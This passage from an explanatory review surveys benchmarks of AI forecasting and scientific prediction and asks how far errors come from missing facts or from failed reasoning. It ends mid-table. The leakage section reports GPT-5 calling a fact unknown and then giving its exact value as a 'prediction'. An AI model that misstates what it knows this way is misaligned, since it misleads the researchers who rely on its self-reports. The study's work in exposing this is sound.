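To separate missing facts from failed inference, Wu and colleagues tested models on 500 events under three conditions: no search, search limited to information from before the model's cutoff, and open search. They call the gain from date-limited search the knowledge gap and the further gain from open search the forecasting gap.

| GPT-5.4's score | Events | No search | Date-limited search | Open search |
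|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Before cutoff | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Date | After cutoff | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Mechanism | Before cutoff | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| Mechanism | After cutoff | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| Yes/no | Before cutoff | 49% | 62% | 61% |
| Yes/no | After cutoff | 53% | 49% | 55% |

For dates after the cutoff, the knowledge gap is 0.31 − 0.24 = 0.07 and the forecasting gap is 0.75 − 0.31 = 0.44. Wu and colleagues infer that access to earlier research is not enough for good forecasts.

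The names of the two gaps are too strong. With open search, a model can read the publication date, so the 0.44 is the advantage of looking up an answer over predicting it. This is an unusually clean measure of the retrieval-prediction gap because the questions, format and scoring stay the same. But it can't show that the model forecasts badly, because even an ideal forecaster would gain a lot from seeing the answer. Nobody can work out from the science which month a journal will publish a paper.

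Before the cutoff, the knowledge gap for dates is 0.44, presumably because date-limited search can already find the paper. We would therefore expect the reversal at the cutoff, which Wu and colleagues treat as a main finding, from any model that is better at looking up dates than at guessing them.

The mechanism scores are more informative. On questions from after the cutoff, GPT-5.4 got 92% when it could look up the answer, 77% with only earlier research, and 82% with no search. Its retrieval-prediction gap on mechanisms was only 10 to 15 points, or 13 to 20 after correcting for chance. Earlier research didn't help, and may have drawn the model toward approaches that were already popular. These figures come from about 100 questions, and the date figures from about half as many, so differences of a few points could be noise.

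### The human comparison

People did better than GPT-4o when Wu and colleagues gave them the same material, which GPT-4o had found with date-limited search on 100 AI-related events. The participants got 73% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and 67% of the mechanism questions, compared with 40%. Their date score was 0.65, compared with 0.54.

The yes/no result is good evidence that people can, to some extent, tell real AI results from altered ones. It is weaker evidence about current models, because GPT-4o has the earliest cutoff of the six models. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 82% of CUSP's AI mechanism questions right, although many of those events came before its cutoff. On AI yes/no questions, it got only 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60%, so people may still have done better on those.

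The participants also answered after the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized, but someone who follows AI will know roughly what later systems could do, even if they don't recognize the paper. An expert in catalysts or opioid receptors might benefit less from hindsight, or not at all.

### Predicting conclusions from a research question

GPT-5.4 looks better on a different test, *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026), which asked four models to predict the conclusions of 45 recent papers on materials. The models first saw only the topic and the research question, then also the null hypothesis, and finally the experimental procedure.

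GPT-5 broke each paper's conclusions into separate claims about what affects what, did the same for the predictions, and scored how well the two sets agreed. The F1 score combines how accurate the predicted claims were with how many of the paper's claims they covered. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 out of 1 when given only the topic and question. Adding the null hypothesis helped more than adding the procedure.

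This is probably too generous. GPT-5 wrote each research question after reading the finished paper, so the question may hint at the answer. Papers also tend to report that a treatment worked, which makes "it will improve the material" a good guess. Still, predicting the direction of an effect is a large part of what scientists do before an experiment, and CUSP's yes/no questions hardly test it because they ask whether somebody will publish an exact result by an exact month.

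### Research tasks compared with ordinary science questions

Two further benchmarks compare kinds of scientific work instead of testing forecasts. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,125 questions covering 43 research scenarios, such as planning how to synthesize a molecule. The best scores were 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in chemistry and physics. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, GPT-5 averaged 66% across the scenarios, compared with 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

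The 20-point difference is poor evidence of a retrieval-prediction gap. GPQA-Diamond requires a lot of reasoning, and some of the research questions require only a calculation. Scores also vary much more within the new benchmark than between the two benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning syntheses but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a readout of how its atoms respond to a magnetic field.

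One scenario does separate knowing a rule from applying it. Lipinski's rule of five uses a molecule's weight, solubility in fat, and hydrogen-bonding groups to predict whether it would work as a pill. DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without generating reasoning first, classified 65% of molecules correctly. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before it answers, classified all of them correctly. Song and colleagues describe the two as having the same base model. The rule is standard in pharmacology textbooks, so V3.1's lower score probably reflects trouble working through the steps.

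Song and colleagues also gave models whole projects, in which a simulator tested each proposal and returned the result. No model was good at predicting the properties of transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet three models found the complex with the highest polarizability among 1.37 million candidates in fewer than 100 suggestions. With feedback after each round, they could improve their guesses without predicting any single result precisely. In synthesis, by contrast, models answered individual questions well but often proposed invalid multi-step routes.

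*LifeSciBench*, an OpenAI paper by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks by 173 scientists that cover everyday work in biology and drug development. Each task has an average of 25 grading criteria, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, had a pass rate of 36.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.6%.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives GPT-Rosalind's pass rates for several types of work:

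| Type of task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 71.1% |
| Translation from laboratory to clinic | 57.7% |
| Design, optimization and prediction | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |

These results only partly fit a retrieval-prediction gap. Models scored highest on explaining known science and near the bottom on prediction, but analyzing existing data was just as hard for them as design and prediction. They also did well on translation, which includes judging how a drug might behave in patients. The category for explaining known science has only nine tasks.

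Difficulty with attached files and exact answers explains the pattern better. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links, and it passed 14.8% of tasks with numerical answers. The models could browse the internet freely, so access to published facts was probably not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues found that the models often identified relevant evidence but missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete.

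OpenAI has also tested models on LabWorkBench, which is closer to pure prediction. Its questions are about how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the outcome, and they draw on proprietary data that models can't have seen in training. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. These scores would be easier to interpret with a chance rate or working scientists' scores for comparison.

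### Tests of newer models

None of the scores above come from the GPT-6 models, which are much stronger in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI, where the best score in July was 30.2%. CUSP scores have very likely risen too, at least on mechanisms, though better reasoning won't help a model predict which month a paper will appear.

*Science Prediction Universe* (November 2026) is a better-designed test of these models. It has 116 scored tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Agents, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, must commit to a prediction of each experiment's outcome before seeing it, so publication dates don't matter.

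Results on AI experiments suggest that the right background facts can matter more than the choice of model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) had models rank untried changes to AI systems by how well they would work. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose to 0.77 when the models also received lessons from earlier experiments on the same system. In one comparison of 13 models, the weakest model with these lessons (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). CUSP's date-limited search helped far less, perhaps because a general literature search rarely finds results from such closely related experiments.

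## Can models that search the web forecast world events?

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions about politics, economics and other world events. These systems combine one or more language models with search tools and software that guides the research. They seem weaker at revising a forecast as news arrives.

### How a live forecasting test works

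A live test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorized the answer and can't find it online. The forecasting site Metaculus runs one of the main live tests. In its spring 2026 tournament, it released a new question every two hours, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Each question came with background and exact rules for deciding the answer. AI bots had 90 minutes to research each question and submit probabilities. Metaculus scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

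Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their track records, answered about a third of the same questions. These "Pros" had three days for each question and could read each other's comments. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

A good forecast requires finding evidence and then weighing it. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign by the end of the month, and past cases suggest a 20% chance. The forecaster then finds a report that the prime minister has withdrawn support. If such reports appear in 60% of cases where a minister resigns and 15% of cases where the minister stays, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

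(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.60 / 0.15) = 0.25 × 4 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. If three more newspapers repeat the same report, the forecast should stay at 50%, because the repeats add no new evidence.

A forecaster who stays at 20% may have missed the report, or may have read it and given it no weight. The final score is the same either way. Experimenters can tell these failures apart by giving several forecasters the same evidence, or by varying the evidence given to one forecaster.

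Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own, which share one prompt but use different models or search tools. With news from the same service, AskNews, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question on its high reasoning setting and 4.6 on its standard one, where 0 is the average for these bots. More reasoning gave a higher score in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared this way. The improvement probably came from weighing the evidence better, since the search service stayed the same.

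### Bots are nearly level with professionals on Metaculus

To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and does the same for the ten Pros. It picks the bots by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect who gets in. When the answer to a yes/no question turns out to be "yes", the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

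If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 80%, and the answer is "yes", the bots score −29. If the answer is "no", the formula uses the probabilities of "no", so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +69.

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
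| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the summer result. On yes/no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. An average of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less.

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though the teams may still differ. If the season had about 100 shared questions, as in spring, this p-value implies that the data would fit a true lead of about 6 points for either side, but not a 20-point lead like the one in 2025.

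In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. This could happen if the Pros were a little more confident. For example, if both teams think an event is unlikely, the Pros might say 3% and the bots 6%. The Pros then gain 3 points if the event doesn't happen and lose 69 if it does, so they win nearly every such question without necessarily being more accurate overall.

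Individual Pros still have an advantage over bots. In summer, the four best Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, presumably because the weak bots diluted the strong ones.

The best bots also do more than prompt a strong model once. In spring, the highest-ranked bot that used Metaculus's simple prompt came 18th out of 173. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, according to its maker.

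AI systems are also doing well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which people and bots compete against each other. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

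### ForecastBench and market prices

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions come from databases, such as records of share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its Brier Index converts the Brier score to a scale where higher is better:

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty, since forecasters answer different questions. It then converts the result to a scale on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50.

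AI systems matched superforecasters on the database questions in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. By July, a system called Cassi ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on them, and combines forecasts from several models.

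The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that Cassi and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. This came a little sooner than expected. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which used results up to October 2025, gave November 2026 as its central projection for parity.

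The main objection is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that they worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but its criticism is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The Metaculus results partly address these concerns, because the Pros forecast at about the same time as the bots and could see each other's reasoning.

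Another complication is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by copying that price. The table gives Brier Index scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
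| Market price shown to forecasters, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows show the difference between having good evidence and using it well. Without the price, the test models did barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Giving them the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but copying it would have raised them further, because their adjustments made a good forecast worse on average.

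Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the market. The article says they lost to the older price they were shown, but the calculation uses a newer price that no forecaster had in the prompt, so the comparison was slightly harder than the article implies. Even so, three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than the older price.

It is less certain that anyone beats the market. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat it when Dominus tested them individually, but neither result is significant after correcting for all 527 tests. Dominus argues that no correction is necessary because other people had already singled out these two. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it scored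 well on this same leaderboard, possibly with some luck.

A system that could reliably beat market prices should make money. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes such claims, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to report it. The leaderboards are better evidence because they include the systems that failed.

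### FutureSim: replaying three months of news

Live tests are slow and hard to repeat. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a system on its main leaderboard, and by then the news and prices that the system saw have changed. Tests such as Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction markets, have the same problem.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays past news one day at a time. It tests models on 330 questions about events between January 1 and March 28, 2026, all after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The questions come from Al Jazeera articles and have no answer options.

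The simulation starts on December 24, 2025, with about 7.1 million older news articles, and another 244,000 are added as it runs. Each simulated day, the model can search the articles published so far and change any of its forecasts before moving on to the next day. When an event happens, the simulation gives the model the answer, which it can use to improve its other forecasts. The model has no access to the live web, and the articles are stored copies, so later edits can't reveal the future.

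For each question, a model can name up to five outcomes and give each a probability. Goel and colleagues show a forecast by GPT-5.5 of who would become Nepal's prime minister:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Balendra Shah | 34% |
| Khagendra Sunar | 18% |
| Sushila Karki | 12% |
| Kulman Ghising | 8% |
| Gagan Thapa | 5% |

The score is 1 minus the sum of squared errors, so higher is better, unlike the ordinary Brier score. If Shah wins, the forecast scores

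1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.51

If somebody not on the list wins, it scores −0.17. Leaving a question blank scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores −1.

GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin. At the end of the simulation, its top answer was right on 24.8% of the questions, which is much more impressive than 25% on a four-option test. But it was often overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its top answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

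The open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored below zero with their standard software, so leaving every question blank would have scored higher. They rose above zero when Goel and colleagues gave them better memory tools and forecasting instructions. Some of their weakness therefore came from the software around the model.

Goel and colleagues also changed what GPT-5.5 could read and when it made its forecasts:

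| Condition | Correct top answers |
|---|---|
| One search per question, the day before the event | about 16% |
| Simulation with no new articles | 17.9% |
| Simulation with daily news | 24.8% |
| Fresh forecast with full search, the day before the event | 31.2% |

New articles and the ability to search repeatedly clearly helped. But GPT-5.5 scored 6.4 points higher when it started afresh the day before each event than when it had followed the news for weeks. Goel and colleagues interpret this as a failure to update efficiently. Divided attention may explain part of the difference, because the model worked on one question at a time when it started afresh, instead of managing hundreds.

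Another experiment is stronger evidence of poor updating. Goel and colleagues started every model with the weak initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. The models learned along the way that these forecasts were losing points, but none got back to a score of zero by the end. GPT-5.5's own initial forecasts scored above zero, so it would have done better to replace the Qwen forecasts with its own. Claude Fable 5 reportedly had a similar weakness in June 2026, making strong initial estimates but updating them poorly.

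Although GPT-5.5 updated its forecasts poorly, it sometimes moved toward the right answer before Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, on a few questions that appeared in both places. One was the winner of the Super Bowl. It did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election.

### Switching search on and off

Search helped much less in the spring Metaculus tournament. Eleven of Metaculus's own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research tools, except for one that did no research. The bot with AskNews scored higher than the one without research, but the difference was within the margin of error.

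One reason may be that these bots read a single batch of search results, while the models in FutureSim made hundreds or thousands of tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 is also an old model that may not make good use of what it reads.

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice of model does matter. The study described a benchmark to models without naming it and asked them to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on it, from 0 to 100. In one version, the models could search for related papers, but not those that reported the result or introduced the benchmark.

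| Model | Average error, no search | Average error, with search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7 points | 14.0 points | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 points | 20.8 points | 0.9 |

Always guessing the average score would give an error of about 21 points, so search removed most of Qwen3's small advantage over that baseline. Park and colleagues conclude that the value of search depends on how well a model uses what it finds. But GPT-5 searched three times as often and with more varied queries, so it probably had better evidence. Giving both models the same papers would show how much of the difference comes from how well each model weighs the evidence.

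The no-search errors match those for papers from 2023 and 2024, some of which GPT-5 may have seen in training. But memory probably isn't the main reason for its accuracy. On 79 results that Park and colleagues collected as the papers came out, GPT-5's error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, almost the same as before.

Park and colleagues first tried GPT-5's built-in web search, but about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so they built their own search tool that blocked those papers.

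### Leakage in tests on past events

Blocking pages doesn't remove outcomes already stored in a model's weights. Researchers often try to deal with these by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as if it were an earlier date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both safeguards on 2,226 facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026.

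For each fact, they first asked the model to choose the correct value from a few options. They then asked again and had the model also label its answer as known or guessed. Finally, they told it to assume the date was just before the period in question and to predict the value. They measured accuracy on statistics and prices only where repeating the previous month's figure would have been wrong. Random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

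GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but marked only 38% of the facts as known. Correcting for lucky guesses lowers the 76% to about 67%, which is still far above 38%. Among facts from before its knowledge cutoff, it chose the right value for about 75% of those it marked as unknown. Removing the facts a model marks as known therefore leaves most of the leakage in place.

Setting an earlier date for GPT-5 cut the share of facts it reported as known from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In one case, Qian and colleagues told it to assume that the date was December 31, 2020, and to predict Intel's share price at the end of January. Its response listed the outcome as unknown but gave a "prediction" of $55.51, which was exactly right.

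A test on past events would count that answer as a successful forecast. The next table shows how much this can inflate a model's score. All the answers come from the version with an earlier date. Qian and colleagues used each model's accuracy over time to measure when its knowledge ended.

| Model | Accuracy before its knowledge ends | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 29% |
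| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% |

Recent values being harder to predict might explain some of GPT-5's 44-point fall, but it can't explain most of it, because DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell by only 13 points on the same facts. Qian and colleagues put the end of both models' knowledge at the same date. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 38 points on the earlier facts to 7 on the later ones, so leakage can greatly exaggerate one model's advantage over another.

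GPT-5 may only have recognized the correct value among the options, so its statements about its own knowledge weren't necessarily wrong. Forecasting questions without answer options, like those in FutureSim, might therefore leak less, although Qian and colleagues didn't test this.

Stated cutoffs were again only a rough guide to what a model knows. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on events after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Unlike the error in GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff, this one is safe because it only makes researchers discard events they could have used.

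Training a model only on text from before a chosen date would remove the problem. Qian and colleagues tried three families of such models, but the models were very small and scored near chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

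## Does the gap close when the facts are supplied?

Supplying the facts usually raises a model's score, often by 10 to 20 points, but rarely closes the gap. Strong models still get many hard questions wrong even when everything they need is in the prompt.

Experimenters can test whether the gap closes by putting the facts in the prompt. If the model still answers wrongly, missing knowledge can't fully explain the error. Forecasting tests can't rule out that explanation, because a model that searches for its own evidence may never find the right page.

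A right answer is harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts how drug B affects the level of drug A after reading the two facts about the enzyme. It may never have stored those facts, or stored them but failed to recall them. It may also have benefited from a hint, because picking out the two relevant facts from everything known about A and B is part of the reasoning, and the experimenter has already done it.

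### DeR2: one question under four conditions

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeR2, a benchmark that separates finding facts from using them. PhD students wrote each question from a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025. They listed the concepts needed to answer the question, such as theorems and formulas, and picked documents from the paper's references. Some of these documents explain the needed concepts, and others are distractors on the same topic. None contains the answer, so the model has to derive it.

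The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each condition for five of the 14 models, and the average for all 14.

| Model | Question only | Concepts, no documents | Relevant documents | Relevant documents and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
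| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

Retrieval loss is the drop in score when models get the full set of documents instead of the concepts, which averages 75.4 − 51.2 = 24.2 points. About half of it (12.5 points) appears when models have to find the concepts in relevant documents, and the rest (11.7 points) when distractors are added. Reasoning loss is most naturally measured as the shortfall that remains when models have the concepts, 100 − 75.4 = 24.6 points. On these figures, finding the facts and reasoning from them are about equally hard.

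Neither figure would carry over to ordinary research questions, though, because of how the students selected the questions. They tried each one on a model such as DeepSeek-R1, three times without the concepts and three times with them. They normally kept a question only if the model failed every time without the concepts and had mixed results with them. This rule favors questions on which the concepts help but don't prevent every error. The reasoning loss therefore shows that models can fail even when given the concepts, but not how often they would fail on other questions.

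The rule should also have removed questions that models can answer from memory, yet the average score with the question alone was 56%. Perhaps the model that graded the answers was more lenient than the students. Memory helps less on *CL-bench* (2026), whose tasks depend on new or obscure material in the prompt. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of the 1,000 tasks it was given without that material.

### Why documents sometimes made answers worse

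Twelve of the 14 models did worse on DeR2 with the full set of documents than with no documents. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64% to 54%. Ying and colleagues think the documents lead models to abandon a workable approach from memory without building a new one from the text. The two exceptions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each gained about 5 points.

Part of the retrieval loss may come from the test itself. To fit the models' limits, Ying and colleagues cut long texts to 30,000 characters, keeping only the beginning and the end. This would have removed a theorem in the middle of a long paper, so some models may not have received all the facts.

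Ying and colleagues also had a model compare the reasoning of five models with the reference solutions. The five used about 28% of the listed concepts, whether they saw only the question or also had the documents. When the prompt listed the concepts, they used 69%. Having a document that explains a concept was evidently not enough to make a model use it. In one common pattern, a model recognized a definition in the documents but used a more familiar procedure instead of the one that went with the definition.

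When models were given the full set of documents, an average of 40 wrong answers per model lacked a core concept and 40 contained a faulty reasoning step (one answer could have both). When they were given the concepts, the averages were 9 and 8. Each count should come from a sample of 50 wrong answers, but 9 and 8 are too low to account for 50, so the balance between the error types is more informative than the drop. Ying and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors are mostly failures to carry out the steps, but their counts show that models left out a concept that was in the prompt about as often.

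### Giving a small model a stronger model's facts

Expert-written concept lists are expensive, and DeR2's writers earned 2,500 yuan (about $350) per question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, took the facts from a stronger model instead. Their method, KRUX, has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 works through a question and generates its reasoning as text.
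2. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts "knowledge ingredients" from that text. These are general statements that make sense without the question, for example that potassium chlorate breaks down into potassium chloride and oxygen when heated.
3. A smaller model receives the ingredients together with the question.

Li and colleagues read the ingredients from 100 samples of reasoning and found none that gave away the answer. Giving models ingredients extracted from their own reasoning made almost no difference, so extraction alone doesn't seem to add useful information.

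The table shows scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. The small models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning-trained versions had further training on about 462,000 worked math solutions, which taught them to reason at length without teaching them much science.

| Model | With its own ingredients | With DeepSeek-R1's ingredients |
|---|---|---|
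| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, reasoning-trained | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, reasoning-trained | 36.2% | 53.8% |

For both models, supplying the facts helped more than the reasoning training. Qwen gained 13 points from the facts, 5 from the training, and 19 from both, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The facts and the training each helped even when the model already had the other. With both, the models still got almost half the questions wrong.

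These gains don't show whether the small models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. To find out, Li and colleagues extracted facts from the reasoning-trained Qwen and tested both it and the original on them. The original answered correctly on 72% of the facts behind the GPQA questions, and the reasoning-trained version on 73%. Yet putting these facts in the prompt raised the original's score from 34% to 37% on GPQA, and from 59% to 64% on a selection of MMLU-Pro questions.

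The training seems to have made Qwen better at bringing up relevant facts it already had. That is partly recall, but choosing which facts are relevant is also reasoning, and this experiment can't separate the two.

Li and colleagues also combined ten science benchmarks into SciReas, a suite of 15,567 questions. To get a set that depends more on reasoning, they picked 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with much more. On this harder set, SciReas-Pro, extra thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points, compared with 3 on the whole suite. The difference is partly due to how the questions were selected, because removing those that are easy at any setting would widen it. Supplying the facts on SciReas-Pro would be a better test of reasoning, but the main KRUX experiments used GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a biology benchmark.

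### Missing or unused knowledge about patents

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate missing facts from unused ones more directly in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They showed models pairs of patents with very similar wording and asked whether both patents described the same invention. The correct answer was always no, because patent examiners had approved each one as new, but Llama 3.1 8B judged about 70% of the pairs to be the same.

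Wu and colleagues then had Llama write questions about each patent, such as what a component does, to help it tell the patents apart. Adding the questions to the prompt helped a little, and adding Llama's own answers helped much more. Answers drawn from computer-science papers helped most, but the further gain was smaller than the gain from Llama's own answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that Llama had most of the useful knowledge but wasn't using it.

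This experiment's weakness is that the right answer is always "different". Anything that makes a model say "different" more often will look like better understanding, and several paragraphs of detail about each patent might do that whatever they contain. The models' answers were easy to sway. Mistral 7B tended to say yes both when asked whether two patents were different and when asked whether they were the same. Including pairs that describe the same invention would show whether Llama had become more accurate or just more likely to say "different".

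The papers may also have lacked the facts that Llama needed. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much knowledge was missing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a small model can fail to use what it knows, but it doesn't establish that this was the main cause of Llama's errors.

### Finding and combining passages in long texts

A long document supplies the facts but leaves the model to find them. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 tasks in English and Chinese, with texts of up to about 256,000 tokens. Prominent models averaged above 80 out of 100 on finding and ranking passages, but 58 on grouping and counting information from across a text.

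Those two averages aren't directly comparable, because models get partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, while some of the grouping tasks require an exact answer. It's better to compare tasks that depend on one part of a text with tasks that depend on the whole of it, since most of these come in pairs with the same scoring. Scores were 7 to 11 points lower on the whole-text tasks.

Even this drop doesn't prove that models have trouble combining what they find. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of finding any one passage. If a question needs three passages, its chance of finding them all is 0.95³, or about 86%, which is a drop of 9 points before the model combines anything.

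Text length alone seems to matter less than it used to, at least for the strongest model in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts 32 times as long. Smaller models can still struggle to use evidence in a long text. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared how three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters performed on long texts and on short retrieved passages. On artificial questions, they scored 0.51–0.54 out of 1 with the long text and 0.85–0.99 with the passages. On questions adapted from HotpotQA, which draws on several Wikipedia articles, they did better with the long text (0.67–0.73) than with the passages (0.56–0.59), perhaps because the search had missed information needed for the answer.

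*RECON* (Arya, 2026) provides stronger evidence of failed reasoning. A program generated the facts of 24 fictional criminal, medical and financial cases, and a language model turned each into a long case file. Models answer questions such as which conclusions still stand after a laboratory finds that a sample was contaminated. The best model answered 22.4% of the questions correctly from the case file. The best result was 54.6% when models had the program's structured record of the facts and how they depend on each other.

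The structured record removes almost all the work of finding facts, but 45% of the answers were still wrong. Scores were lowest on questions about timing and about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Some of these questions are ambiguous. When people checked a sample of 200, their majority answer matched the answer key 86% of the time. That mismatch could explain perhaps 14 of the 45 percentage points, which leaves a large share for errors in reasoning.

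### When search is the weakest link

Other studies attribute most of the failures to search. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that each require two to four facts from different news articles. Their search software returned the passages most similar in meaning to the question. The top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

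This kind of search does badly because the second fact often looks unrelated to the question until the reader knows the first. A search for how drug B affects the level of drug A will find pages about A and B, but it may miss the page on the enzyme that connects them if that page mentions neither drug.

GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from the top ten passages returned by a search, and 86% when the prompt contained every source article along with 20 irrelevant ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 48% and 82%. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison covers only 50 questions, and the search covered 609 articles while the other prompts contained about two dozen. But when given every source article, both models did well despite the distractors, unlike most models on DeR2. A likely reason is that the news questions require connecting or comparing stated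 facts, while DeR2 requires a derivation.

Suzgun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the news chatbots described earlier. They had three language models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant enough | 38.8% |
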